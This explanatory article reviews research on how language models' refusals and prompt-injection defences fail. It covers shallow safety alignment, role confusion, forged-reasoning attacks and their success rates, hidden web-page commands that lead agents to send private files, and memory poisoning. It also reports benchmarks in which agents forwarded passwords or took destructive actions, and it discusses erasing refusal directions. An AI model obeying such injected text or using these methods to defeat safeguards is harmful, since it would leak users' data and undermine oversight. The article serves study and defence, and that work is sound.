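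Syntactic-domain reliance could be one case of mismatched generalization. Mismatched generalization predicts that a model will fail to refuse requests in unfamiliar forms, which would naturally explain why changing a request's tense or putting it in verse can work. But the syntactic hypothesis predicts that a familiar form makes refusal less likely if the model learned it from data in which every prompt got an answer. OLMo's response to the exact reasoning text fits the syntactic hypothesis better, because the model had probably seen that text many times, but memorization would explain the response equally well.

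Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the results in the table. The synonym version of the reasoning text should have been less familiar to OLMo than the original, but it barely lowered refusals. The mathematics text also made the requests look less like refusal examples, and refusals mostly rose. Mismatched generalization is hard to test unless researchers measure how much a prompt differs from the refusal examples before they try it. Without that measurement, any jailbreak that works can count as evidence that training failed to generalize.

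Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt described a second kind of failure, competing objectives. Developers train a model to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. Some of the paper's prompts include a harmless-looking instruction about how to respond. Training discourages models from refusing harmless instructions, so the model follows this one and then gives the harmful answer. The reasoning text may have worked partly this way, since it was also a harmless instruction that OLMo had learned to follow. This explanation depends on the instruction's meaning, so it can't account for the nonsense version.

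A more specific explanation comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), which found that refusal training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response, a weakness it calls shallow safety alignment. A model that starts with an apology will normally go on to refuse, but it has learned much less about how to stop once it has agreed to help. Princeton University reports that attackers can exploit this by getting a chatbot to begin its response with a few cooperative words.

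A small change in a model's probabilities could cause a large drop in refusals. Suppose OLMo assigns a 55% probability to beginning with a refusal and 45% to beginning with an answer. It would refuse, because in these experiments it always used the most probable next token. If added text moved ten percentage points from the refusal to the answer, OLMo would begin to answer, and shallow alignment would do little to stop it from continuing. If many of the 1,000 requests were this evenly balanced, a similar shift could reduce the refusal rate from 40% to almost nothing.

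The reasoning text could produce such a change because answers to that instruction in OLMo's training data would have opened with a question or some reasoning. The printed responses to harmful requests often open the same way. This is an inference from the examples, because Shaib and colleagues didn't measure the probabilities of the first tokens.

Later work supports the idea that models can refuse later in a response. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that models still carry internal signals of harm well into an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each token of an unsafe response. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression was 9.0 with a staged training method and 3.3 with a standard one. The models trained in stages also better resisted attacks that supply the start of a response. Prateek Mittal, who co-led the Princeton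 research, told Princeton University that deeper alignment is necessary but not sufficient, and his colleague Peter Henderson warned that it could make chatbots less useful.

Shallow alignment explains why a different opening could be enough to prevent a refusal, but not why the original reasoning text changed OLMo's opening so much more often than synonyms with the same grammar did. The most likely reason is that OLMo had learned how to respond to the original wording.

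## Does it explain prompt injection?

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* tested refusals only on users' own requests, not on instructions hidden in web pages or documents, so applying its result to prompt injection is an inference. It depends on the assumption that models use grammar to identify who is speaking as well as what a prompt is about.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye et al., International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) provides the closest direct evidence. It found that models infer the source of a passage partly from how it is written. One of its smaller experiments tries to separate sentence structure from vocabulary, but the paper didn't study associations between grammar and subject matter.

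### Why the source of an instruction matters

Role tags usually distinguish up to five kinds of text: the developer's instructions (the system role), the user's messages, material that tools fetch, the model's replies, and the reasoning that some models write out before replying. Developers rank these roles in an instruction hierarchy. The developer's instructions outrank the user's, and a model should use text from a tool as information without obeying it. Reasoning has a special status because the model is meant to act on its conclusions.

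A model needs the tags because the words of an instruction don't always show whether to carry it out. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with no attacker. A colleague writes about a team event and asks for an email confirming receipt. The user has asked a simulated email assistant only for a summary, but the assistant, running on a version of Phi-3, tries to send the confirmation. Sending it would have been right if the user had asked for it.

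Following the meaning would prevent the mistake about Paris, but it doesn't help here because Daniel's sentence really is a request. A model can understand the request perfectly and still be wrong to act on it, so removing a model's syntactic-domain reliance wouldn't by itself make it safe from prompt injection.

Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model might resist prompt injection. It could judge text by its source, and so ignore any command in a web page, however the attacker phrases it. Or it could recognize a kind of attack it saw in training, such as a request to upload a file of passwords. A model that relies on recognition may do well on a benchmark of familiar attacks but fail against a new one.

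### Measuring the separation of instructions from data

Zverev and colleagues proposed a way to measure how much the source affects a model's response. Let s be a task, d the material to work on, and x an extra instruction that could go in either place. Write g(a, b) for the spread of responses that model g gives when a is in the position for instructions and b is in the position for data. The separation score is

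sep(g) = E[D(g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d))]

where D measures the difference between the two spreads of responses, and E takes the average over many combinations of task, data and extra instruction. A program that simply joined the two inputs together would score zero, because moving x would change nothing.

Nobody can calculate this exactly for a real model, so the researchers chose extra instructions whose answers contain a telltale word, such as a question about what a group of crows is called. If "murder" turns up in an analysis of a product review, the model has almost certainly answered the question. The practical score is the share of cases where the telltale word doesn't appear when x is in the data, counting only cases where it does appear when x is among the instructions. Suppose a model gives the word in 80 of 100 cases when x is among the instructions, and in 60 of those 80 it also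 gives the word when x is in the data. Its score is 20/80, or 25%.

On a set of 9,160 examples, nine models scored between 13.3% and 73.2%. GPT-4 scored 20.8%, but this rose to 95.3% with a prompt that told it which part to treat as data. GPT-4 may have had an advantage, because the researchers had used it to help write the examples. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't describe newer models. The scores may also make the models look worse than they were, because the researchers put instructions in the system message and data in the user's message, while developers train chatbots to do what users ask.

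The definition is more useful here than the scores. It involves moving an unchanged sentence from one place to another, which shows whether the source makes a difference but not which features of the sentence led a model to obey. To identify those features, a researcher has to keep the sentence where it is and change how it is written, or look at what happens inside the model.

### Probes that learn only from the tags

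Ye and colleagues wanted to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to identify which role the model assigned to each token. Ordinary conversations would make poor training data because text tagged as a user's message also sounds like one, so the probe could learn to recognize questions without learning anything about the tags.

They avoided this by wrapping each passage of ordinary web text in the tags for each of the five roles in turn. This produced about 1,250 tagged sequences for each model. Since the same words appeared under every tag, the probe could distinguish the roles only by the tag's effect on the model's activations. The researchers also added filler text in places so that the probe couldn't identify the role by distance from the start of the prompt. For each token, the finished probe gives a probability for each role.

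They then applied the probes to a short conversation about growing tomatoes, generated with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The probes had never seen a conversation in training, but with the correct tags in place, the model's reasoning scored 85% on average as reasoning, while the user's messages scored 3% and the replies 5%. When the researchers removed all the tags, the reasoning still scored 83%. When they wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, the reasoning scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text.

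Those three figures come from a single conversation in one model, but a larger test gave similar results. The researchers put user messages from 200 real conversations in tool tags and ran them through four models. This resembles an injection, in which text that sounds like a user's arrives from a web page. If the tags had determined the internal role, the user scores would have fallen close to zero.

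| Model | User score in user tags | User score in tool tags | Tool score in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Changing the tags lowered the user score by only 3 to 12 percentage points. The probes were trained only on tags, so their response to untagged and wrongly tagged text suggests that tags and writing style affect the same internal signal, and that style usually affects it more.

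Grammar may not be what makes a passage sound like a user. A real message differs from a web page in subject, vocabulary, punctuation and length as well as structure. Users also don't have one characteristic sentence type, so if models recognize them by syntactic template, they must have learned quite a few templates. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) classified real prompts and found that commands made up 34% in 2023 and 28% in 2025, while questions seeking information made up 32% and 31%. Some prompts combined the two.

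### Taking the style out of forged reasoning

The most informative experiment about grammar concerns the reasoning role. Ye and colleagues devised an attack that adds text resembling the model's own reasoning, hoping the model will act on its conclusion. They tested it with 313 harmful requests on six OpenAI models. Without the forged reasoning, the requests succeeded at most 4% of the time. With it, they succeeded 17% to 52% of the time in the GPT-5 family and more than 80% of the time in the other three models.

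The forgeries' success depended much more on their style than on the quality of their argument. Forgeries that gave an absurd reason for complying succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for those that gave a plausible one. When the researchers had another model rewrite the forgeries in ordinary language, keeping the argument, average success fell from 61% to 10%. Across the full set, the rewriting also lowered the probe's score for reasoning from 79% to 29%. The model's real reasoning scored 68%.

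The rewriting removed characteristic words and sentence structure together, so on its own it can't show which was responsible. An appendix to the paper changes one feature at a time, using gpt-oss-20b.

| What the rewriting changed | Score as reasoning | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79% | 61% |
| First-person plural pronouns | 75% | 58% |
| The most characteristic two-word phrase | 65% | 42% |
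| The five most characteristic two-word phrases | 60% | 42% |
| Sentence structure | 42% | 26% |
| All of the style | 20% | 10% |

Changing the sentence structure lowered success by 35 percentage points, the largest effect of any single change. This is the best evidence so far that syntax affects which role a model assigns to a passage. Replacing one common phrase lowered success by 19 points, so vocabulary also matters. This model's real reasoning always opens with a token that lacks a leading space, so the probe was sensitive even to whether a token for the same word included one, a difference that part-of-speech tags can't represent.

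The drops for structure, phrases and pronouns add up to 57 points, more than the 51 points for removing all the style, so either the categories overlap or their effects don't simply add. Overlap is likely because reasoning text is full of clipped fragments, which the structural rewriting turned into standard prose. That usually means adding missing subjects, articles and verbs, which changes the vocabulary too. The researchers told the rewriting model to change only one feature at a time, but they don't report measuring how well it did this.

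Some figures in the table also don't match the rest of the paper. The table gives gpt-oss-20b a success rate of 61% before any rewriting, but the main test put that model above 80%, and 61% is the average over all six models. After full rewriting, the score as reasoning is 20% in the table but 29% elsewhere. Perhaps the one-at-a-time test used a different set of attempts. The order of the effects is probably sound, but their exact sizes need checking.

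Even at face value, the result is quite different from syntactic-domain reliance, because the structural feature is a general style of writing across a whole paragraph rather than a particular sequence of tags. Connecting the two findings would require filling a template common in one role with unrelated words and showing that the model still assigns the passage to that role. Nonsense with the right template did so badly in the fine-tuning experiment that we can't assume this would work.

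In these tests, the forged reasoning was in the user's message, next to the user's harmful request. Ye and colleagues call this prompt injection because the text imitates a more trusted role, but on the narrower definition it is a jailbreak. In separate tests with web pages, ordinary injected commands succeeded no more than 2% of the time on most models and 26% of the time on gpt-oss-20b, while adding forged reasoning raised success to between 56% and 70%. But they report results of the rewriting only for the user-message attacks, so the effect of sentence structure on a true injection remains unmeasured.

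User-style text in tool tags still registered mostly as user text in all four models that the researchers probed, yet most of the models in the web-page test ignored ordinary injections written in a user's voice. A high user score therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will follow a command, and something other than the role signal must have stopped these models. Ye and colleagues think the models recognised familiar attacks, which fits their view that current defences are brittle.

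### What varied in the 1,000 agent trials

In a better-known experiment that does concern injection, Ye and colleagues set up gpt-oss-20b as an agent (a model that can use tools) and asked it to summarize a web page. The page contained a hidden command to send a private file to an outside address. They scored how strongly the command registered as user text, then checked whether the agent obeyed. The attack success rate rose fairly steadily with the score, from 2% in the lowest-scoring group of trials to 70% in the highest.

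The grammar of the command can't explain that rise, because the command was the same every time. The researchers varied only the text around it, using 212 wrappers. Some stated the command's source in plain words, and others imitated the message formats of various models or gave no sign of a source. Wrappers that named the user as the source made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by user score. The researchers chose this method because user text has no uniform style to remove, and because rewording the command might have tested whether the model recognized a familiar attack.

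Wrappers that claim to quote the user may work simply because the claim is persuasive, in which case the internal score would add nothing to a prediction of success. To check, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicted success from both the user score and the role that the wrapper claimed. The coefficient on the user score was 6.01, with a standard error of 1.30. If the score runs from 0 to 1, as its definition implies, a rise of ten percentage points multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8 (e raised to the power 0.601), whatever role the wrapper claims. The score therefore helps predict success even after accounting for the claimed role. The regression doesn't show that the score causes the model to obey, because a wrapper could raise the score and separately make the command more persuasive.

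Position is another cue, and it does not depend on syntax. In the same model, untagged text from the middle of ordinary conversations scored close to 100% as system text when the researchers moved it to the beginning of the prompt. A correctly tagged system message placed 100 tokens into the prompt scored only 5%.

The broader account is that models infer who is speaking from cues that usually accompany that speaker, and that attackers can imitate most of these cues. Sentence structure is one such cue, at least in text that resembles reasoning. However, Ye and colleagues trained probes on only four models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and they assumed that a model represents roles in a form that a simple linear classifier can read. Injections also don't always require a mistake about the speaker. In Howard's algebra quiz, the user had asked for complete answers to the document, so an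 assistant could correctly identify the source of the hidden sixth problem and still solve it.

### Commands, conditions and statements

If models treat the form of a command as a sign of authority, an injected command should work better than the same content in another form. Studies that varied the grammatical mood of injected text have produced conflicting results, and none changed only the grammar.

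*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) compared plain commands with conditional ones, which tell an agent to act when a later event occurs. Across 896 pairs matched by malicious goal, the conditional version succeeded at least as often on every model. Llama-3.1-8B carried out 13.4% of the plain commands and 18.6% of the conditional ones. Two Qwen2.5 models carried out none of the plain commands and 2.1% of the conditional ones. The gap was widest in the models that were best at resisting plain commands.

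A conditional sentence differs from a plain command in meaning as well as structure. It postpones the action until a later turn of the conversation, when the agent may be doing related work and the request may look less out of place. Both versions had the same two turns, and the plain command never produced the malicious action in the second, so the extra turn didn't help by itself. But the requested delay may have helped, and that would be an effect of the sentence's meaning rather than its syntactic template.

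*Hidden in Memory* (2026) found that explicit requests worked better than indirect wording at planting false information in the notes an agent keeps between conversations. The study combined five kinds of wording with four ways of presenting the text and tested each combination 30 times on each of three models. Explicit requests to save the information succeeded 95.8% of the time on Kimi K2.6 and 97.5% on GPT-5.4, while indirect wording succeeded 3.3% and 8.3% of the time. The attack succeeded less often on Claude Haiku 4.5, at 24.2% for explicit requests and 0% for indirect wording. Presentation mattered much less than wording.

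*ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse on a much smaller scale. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 three web pages that looked the same and were delivered in the same way, but used different kinds of sentence. The model checked a command against other sources, but it accepted a false value stated as fact and used it in its work. The paper concludes that statements get past all the defences, but three cases on one model are far too few to support that.

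The two results may be compatible, because the attacks require different things of the agent. To save a note, the agent has to take an action, and a vague remark gives it no reason to. To put a false figure in a report, it only has to accept the figure as true. On a strict definition, the false figure may not be prompt injection, because the page contained no instruction. The model could have identified the source correctly and been wrong only to trust it.

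*Imperative Interference* (2026) draws on the philosophy of speech acts, which distinguishes what a sentence means from what a speaker does by saying it. The study compares commands with statements in developers' own instructions, so its results don't apply directly to untrusted text. But it reports that the same content had different effects in different languages, and attributes this to differences in the force of the imperative. If that is right, a model's response to a command depends on conventions about using commands as well as on sentence structure. Klerings and colleagues kept the meaning more constant while varying grammatical mood, but they tested users' own harmful requests rather than untrusted text.

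### Detectors that respond to surface cues

Defences can have the same weakness as the models they protect. A direct example comes from *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), which tests ways of finding injections among opinions submitted by citizens. One method uses spaCy's parser to look for imperative verbs and labels a text an injection if it finds more than one. The researchers built this method to compare it with a language model that does the same job.

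Citizens often write their opinions as demands, such as "Leave the UK", which is one of the paper's examples of an imperative. Because the rule relies on a grammatical cue, it could flag somebody who makes two such demands and miss an attacker who writes in statements.

Other defences learn their cues from examples. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines what they learn. The researchers tested Llama 3 and Mistral after fine-tuning with two defences, StruQ and SecAlign, and also tested several separate programs that screen prompts before they reach a model. All the test prompts were harmless, so every refusal was a mistake.

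In one test, each prompt contained two unrelated exam questions. With the StruQ defence, Llama 3 refused 6% of the questions that came first and 90% of those that came second. Without it, the figures were 0.5% and 4%. Mistral with SecAlign refused 1.1% of the first questions and 89.6% of the second. Injected instructions had usually come late in the training examples, and the models seem to have learned to treat late text as suspicious. The model trained on Spanish code and English prose made the same kind of error.

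A second test used words that are common in attacks but also have innocent uses. The table shows how often five screening programs rejected harmless prompts. The last column shows how often they rejected the same prompts after the researchers removed the suspicious words.

| Program | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with suspicious words | Same prompts, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
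| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The last column is a fairer comparison than the difference between the first two, which Li and colleagues emphasize, because the first two columns come from different collections of prompts. That difference reaches 49 points for Lakera Guard, but removing the words lowered its rejections by only 11 points, so most of the gap must come from something else about the prompts. For ProtectAI v2, the words account for about 30 points of the 40-point gap.

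In a control that bears on syntax, the researchers also inserted a technical term of similar length and the same part of speech instead of a suspicious word. They report that this didn't raise rejections in the same way. The sentence kept its sequence of part-of-speech tags, so the programs were responding to the word itself. It's still unknown whether grammar explains some of what remained after the words were removed, because nobody varied it. The results therefore support the general idea that safety training can teach shallow cues, but they show this only for position and vocabulary.

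### How well models resist injection in 2026

Wei and colleagues ran one of the larger recent tests. They built 120 scenarios in which an agent works through a long series of office tasks and comes across hostile content in a file of working instructions, an email or a web page. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent completed the harmful action. In spring 2026, running on the same agent software, the five models had these overall rates:

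| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.0% |

Attack success varied with the source of the text, averaging 75.5% across the five models for instruction files, 60.5% for email and 43% for web pages. Every model showed this order, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models ignore where text comes from. But the comparison is imperfect because the researchers tailored the attacks to each channel, and an agent is supposed to follow its instruction files.

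The type of harm also mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never forwarded passwords or carried out a destructive action, while GPT-5.1 did each in at least 60% of the relevant cases. The software around the model made a difference too. Claude Sonnet 4.6's overall rate rose from 40.0% to 48.6% under a different agent program, although the second figure appears to come from 72 scenarios instead of 120, judging by the percentages.

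Success rates were very different in other tests. In the September 2026 comparison of plain and conditional commands, conditional commands succeeded about a third of the time on Grok-4.20 and about 13% on GPT-4.1. In the memory tests published in May, the best wording almost always worked on GPT-5.4. These rates aren't comparable, because the attacks, goals and definitions of success all differ. Wei and colleagues, for instance, repeatedly refined their attacks against leading models before the final test.

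A low success rate on a fixed set of attacks can also be misleading. Ye and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which human attackers who could adjust their methods came close to 100% success against models with nearly perfect benchmark scores. The 2026 results show that injection was still a serious problem for models in use that spring, but not how much the models released since then have improved. A developer's claim of improvement would be more convincing if it were based on tests with attackers who could adapt.

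## What would have to be found inside the network?

All the evidence about syntax in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* comes from comparing prompts with answers. These comparisons can show that changing the wording changed the answer, but several internal processes could produce the same change. When OLMo-2-7B-Instruct refused only 2.5% of harmful requests that followed a reasoning instruction, it could have been responding to the instruction's grammar, recalling its exact words, or doing the exercise it set. Testing more prompts can only partly separate these explanations, because any rewording changes several things at once. Substituting synonyms also changes how familiar the phrase is, and substituting nonsense words removes the exercise along with the meaning.

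The alternative is to examine what happens between the prompt and the answer. A language model processes text in a series of layers. For each token, every layer receives a long list of numbers, called an activation, and adds to its values. The last layer's activation for the last token determines the probabilities of the next token. With an open model, researchers can record activations to see what information they contain, and change them partway through a run to test which of it the model uses.

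### Syntax in the activations

In 2019, Hewitt and Manning tested whether activations contain the grammatical tree of a sentence. The tree links each word to the word it depends on, and the distance between two words is the number of links separating them. In "The doctor near the actor danced", for example, "doctor" and "danced" are one link apart despite the three words between them. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) describes their method, which looks for a single matrix B that turns distances between activations into distances in the tree:

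d(i, j) ≈ ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

Here h_i is the activation for word i. If the same matrix works on new sentences, a simple linear calculation can recover the shape of their trees. The method doesn't recover the type or direction of each link, as *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) points out, so it can't distinguish a subject from an object.

More recent work deals directly with sequences of part-of-speech tags. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) collected about 2,000 pairs of short English sentences that have the same sequence of tags but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". They also had language models paraphrase each original sentence and translate it into six languages. They recorded the activations for all these sentences in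 DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters.

To isolate a template, they averaged the activations of many sentences that shared it. The meanings differed, so they mostly cancelled out, leaving a vector that Acevedo and colleagues call the syntactic centroid. Averaging a sentence's translations gave a semantic centroid in the same way. They could then remove either one from a sentence's activation X by subtracting the part of X that lies along the centroid S:

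X′ = X − (X·S / |S|²) S

Two tests measured what was left. The first tested how well a linear classifier could identify a sentence's template. The second checked whether a sentence's paraphrase was among the three sentences most similar to it in the collection. Each figure below is the best result from any layer.

| Removed from the activation | Template named correctly | Paraphrase in the top three |
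|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% | 85% |
| The sentence's semantic centroid | 85% | 66% |
| The sentence's syntactic centroid | 10% | 90% |
| A random semantic centroid | 85% | 83% |
| A random syntactic centroid | 81% | 85% |

Removing the syntactic centroid destroyed most of the information about the template and slightly improved paraphrase matching. By this measure, structure and meaning can be separated quite well.

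A second measure compares which sentences are close to one another in two sets of activations, scoring 0 if the sets are unrelated and 1 if every sentence has the same nearest neighbour in both. Sentences with matching templates scored above 0.7 in every layer. Paraphrases scored low in the early layers and high in the central ones, which suggests that the model works out meaning gradually. Removing the semantic centroid hardly affected the similarity between sentences with matching templates, but removing the syntactic centroid made paraphrases less similar, especially in the central layers. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that removing the syntax may also remove information that the meaning depends on, such as where a noun stands in relation to a verb. A researcher who copies structure from one sentence to another may therefore copy some meaning too.

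The results were similar in two much smaller models, Qwen2-7B and Gemma 3 12B. In Pythia-6.9B, whose developers released checkpoints from throughout training, the syntactic centroid accounted for up to half of the activation's squared length very early on, and the semantic centroid's share grew later. This fits the earlier finding that OLMo-7B had learned common templates by its first saved checkpoint. But the sentences studied had at most ten words, and in DeepSeek-V3's central layers the two centroids together accounted for at most about 40% of the squared length. Acevedo and colleagues didn't change any activations while a model was generating text. They mention studying spurious correlations between syntax and meaning as a future use of their method.

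### Information that a model may not use

The classifier that identified templates is a probe, and a probe shows only that information is available. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, asks whether the original model uses what the probe has found. It may not, because an activation can contain information left over from earlier processing that later layers never use (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). BERT's mistakes about subjects in the HANS tests may be an example.

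A probe can also appear to detect a concept that the activations don't contain. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) tested a probe for a concept that was absent from a model's activations. When the concept was uncorrelated with the model's main task, the probe was right about half the time, as expected by chance. Its accuracy rose with the correlation, because the probe could use information about the task instead. This would be a serious problem in the models that Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned, where every relation had exactly one template. A probe trained to identify templates in their prompts could succeed by identifying the relation, even if the activations contained nothing about grammar.

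One way to test whether a model uses a property is to remove the information about it. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) sets out the steps. The researcher first confirms that the information is present, then removes it and checks whether the model's predictions get worse. Removing the same amount of random information should do less damage, and putting the original information back should restore the predictions. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) reports that removing part-of-speech information affected the prediction of some word classes much more than others. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), summarizing the same research, says that a property can be easy to read from the activations and still have little effect on what the model does.

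Removing grammatical information isn't enough to detect syntactic-domain reliance, though, because any competent model needs grammar for legitimate purposes and should perform somewhat worse without it. The hypothesis predicts, more specifically, that replacing one template with another will move the answer towards the second template's domain.

### Does a template hide the harm or only stop the refusal?

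For refusals, researchers have already found a part of the activation that affects behaviour. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones, and recorded the activations at the chat-template tokens that follow the instruction. For each of these positions i and each layer l, they subtracted one average from the other:

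r(i, l) = μ(i, l) − ν(i, l)

Here μ is the average activation for the harmful instructions and ν is the average for the harmless ones. A model with 32 layers and five such tokens would have 160 candidate vectors. The researchers chose the one that best controlled refusals on a separate set of instructions, and called it the refusal direction. Adding it to the activations made models refuse harmless requests, including one for the benefits of yoga. Erasing it stopped them from refusing harmful requests. This is much stronger evidence than a probe gives, because changing the activations changed the behaviour.

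Refusal may involve more than one direction. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that could control it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) reports that 11 kinds of refusal had distinct directions, but adding any of them produced much the same trade-off between more refusals of harmful requests and more refusals of harmless ones.

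The subtraction also leaves open what the direction represents. The models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and answered nearly all the harmless ones, so the difference between the averages could reflect harm, refusal or both. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by studying harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They examined three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters at two points in the prompt, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the chat-template markup after it.

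At the end of the instruction, harmful requests resembled one another whether or not the model went on to refuse them. At the end of the markup, requests that the model refused resembled one another whether or not they were harmful. The researchers turned this into a harm score by measuring how much closer an activation h was to the average harmful request than to the average harmless one, using the cosine of the angle between vectors:

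harm score = average over layers of [cos(h, μ_harmful) − cos(h, μ_harmless)]

Zhao and colleagues calculated a refusal score in the same way at the later position, using averages for refused and accepted requests. Both scores measure similarity, although the researchers call them the model's beliefs. A positive harm score means only that the model's internal representation of a request resembles its representations of harmful requests.

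To check that the harm and refusal directions do different things, the researchers added a question to each request, asking the model to reply "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it could not. For a request about killing the lights in a room, the right reply is "No". Adding the harm direction to the activations of harmless requests made the model switch to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally did not. If both directions had represented harmfulness, both should have changed the reply. The two directions were also nearly perpendicular in Llama 2, with a cosine of about 0.1.

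Zhao and colleagues found both patterns in existing jailbreaks. Persuasive wording sometimes lowered the harm score below zero, as if the model no longer represented the request as harmful. Other methods generally lowered the refusal score, but the harm score sometimes stayed high. Harmless requests that Llama 2 wrongly refused had low harm scores. The researchers take this as support for the idea that shallow syntactic features can trigger a refusal.

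Measuring both the harm score and the refusal score could show how the reasoning text lowered OLMo's refusals. If the template keeps the model from detecting the harm, both scores should fall. If the model still detects the harm but has learned to answer prompts with this grammar, only the refusal score should fall. No published study has measured both scores for syntactic templates. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) found that changing a question's format weakened its refusal signal in Llama-3.1-8B, and less clearly in Qwen3-8B, but they didn't measure harm separately.

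The position of the added text affects how to take the measurement. When the text comes before the request, the instruction still ends with the request, as in Zhao and colleagues' method. When it comes after, the last token belongs to the added text, so a lower harm score there might mean only that the score now describes a harmless sentence. The score can also be wrong. When the researchers used it to detect persuasive jailbreaks that had worked, it identified 41.6% in Llama 2 and 75% in Qwen2. The model may have treated the missed requests as harmless, or the score may have been inaccurate.

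Even accurate scores wouldn't show that grammar weakened a refusal, because memorized wording or a change of task could also weaken it without hiding the harm. To test whether grammar was responsible, a researcher has to change only the structural information in the activations.

### A patching experiment with harmless prompts

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher saves the activations from the Louvre prompt, runs the Colosseum prompt, and overwrites one of its activations with the saved version. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that activation carries information about the landmark. The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. If both prompts were about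 the Colosseum but one asked for its city and the other its country, patching would instead locate the information about which fact to give.

If structure selects the domain, it should affect this choice of fact. Nobody has published the following experiment, but it combines methods already in use. It uses two sentence structures and two kinds of fact, a person's birthplace and their art.

| | Structure A | Structure B |
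|---|---|---|
| Birthplace | Dante was born in the city of | The city of Dante's birth was |
| Art | Dante was trained in the art of | The art of Dante's choice was |

The sentences in each row ask for the same fact with different grammar. The sentences in each column have the same sequence of part-of-speech tags but ask for different facts.

The researcher would fine-tune an OLMo-2 model on birthplaces in structure A and arts in structure B, then fine-tune a second copy with the structures swapped. This would show whether any effect came from the training or from the sentences themselves. Dante would not appear in the fine-tuning data, since the model should already know about him. A small share of the training sentences should be as vague as the ones Shaib and colleagues used, because otherwise the model might rely on the words and not learn to use the structure. The test sentences would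 always specify which fact to give. If an answer still followed the structure, the structure would have overridden the meaning, whereas in the original experiment it may only have supplied information that the wording left out.

Every prompt would end with the same list of possible answers, such as Florence, Urbino, poetry, painting and unknown. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) uses lists like this with patched prompts about capital cities. The shared ending makes the last token the same in every prompt, so the researcher can patch at that position even when the sentences differ in length. Patching every position wouldn't work, because prompts with different numbers of tokens don't line up. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* excluded such pairs for this reason. The last token is also a reasonable place to look because, when *A Unifying Perspective on Language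 Model Representations* (2026) tested patching on active and passive sentences in models including OLMo-2-13B, the effective position moved from the subject in early layers to the final token in late ones.

Next, the researcher needs to isolate the structure. Following Acevedo and colleagues, they would average activations over many everyday sentences with structure A, such as "Anna was seen in the garden of", and do the same for structure B with sentences such as "The lid of Anna's kettle was". The small words have to vary as well, as in "Anna got caught on a wire under". Otherwise the averages would represent a frame of common words instead of a sequence of word classes. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction u. The researcher then replaces only the part of the activation that lies along u:

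h′ = h + [(g − h)·u] u

Here h comes from the question about Dante's birthplace in structure A, and g comes from an everyday sentence in structure B. The everyday sentence has nothing to do with the arts, so a change from "Florence" to "poetry" would be hard to explain except by that sentence's structure.

For comparison, the researcher would take a source question about the art of the painter Raphael. They would first copy its meaning, using averages taken across structures, and then copy a whole activation. If the model then answered "poetry", the patch would have transferred the kind of fact to give, and the model would have looked up that fact for Dante. If it answered "painting", the patch would only have copied Raphael's answer.

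The table gives the predictions for the copy of the model that learned birthplaces in structure A and arts in structure B. In the last four rows, the researcher patches a run of the model on the prompt "Dante was born in the city of".

| Test | Structure selects the domain | The model memorized the exact string | The words set the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the birthplace in structure B, without patching | Towards "poetry" | No consistent move towards "poetry" | "Florence" |
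| Copy only structure B from an everyday sentence | Towards "poetry" | Little change | Little change |
| Copy only the meaning of a question about art | Little change | Little change | Towards "poetry" |
| Copy the whole activation from a question worded as in training | Towards "poetry" | Towards "poetry" | Towards "poetry" |
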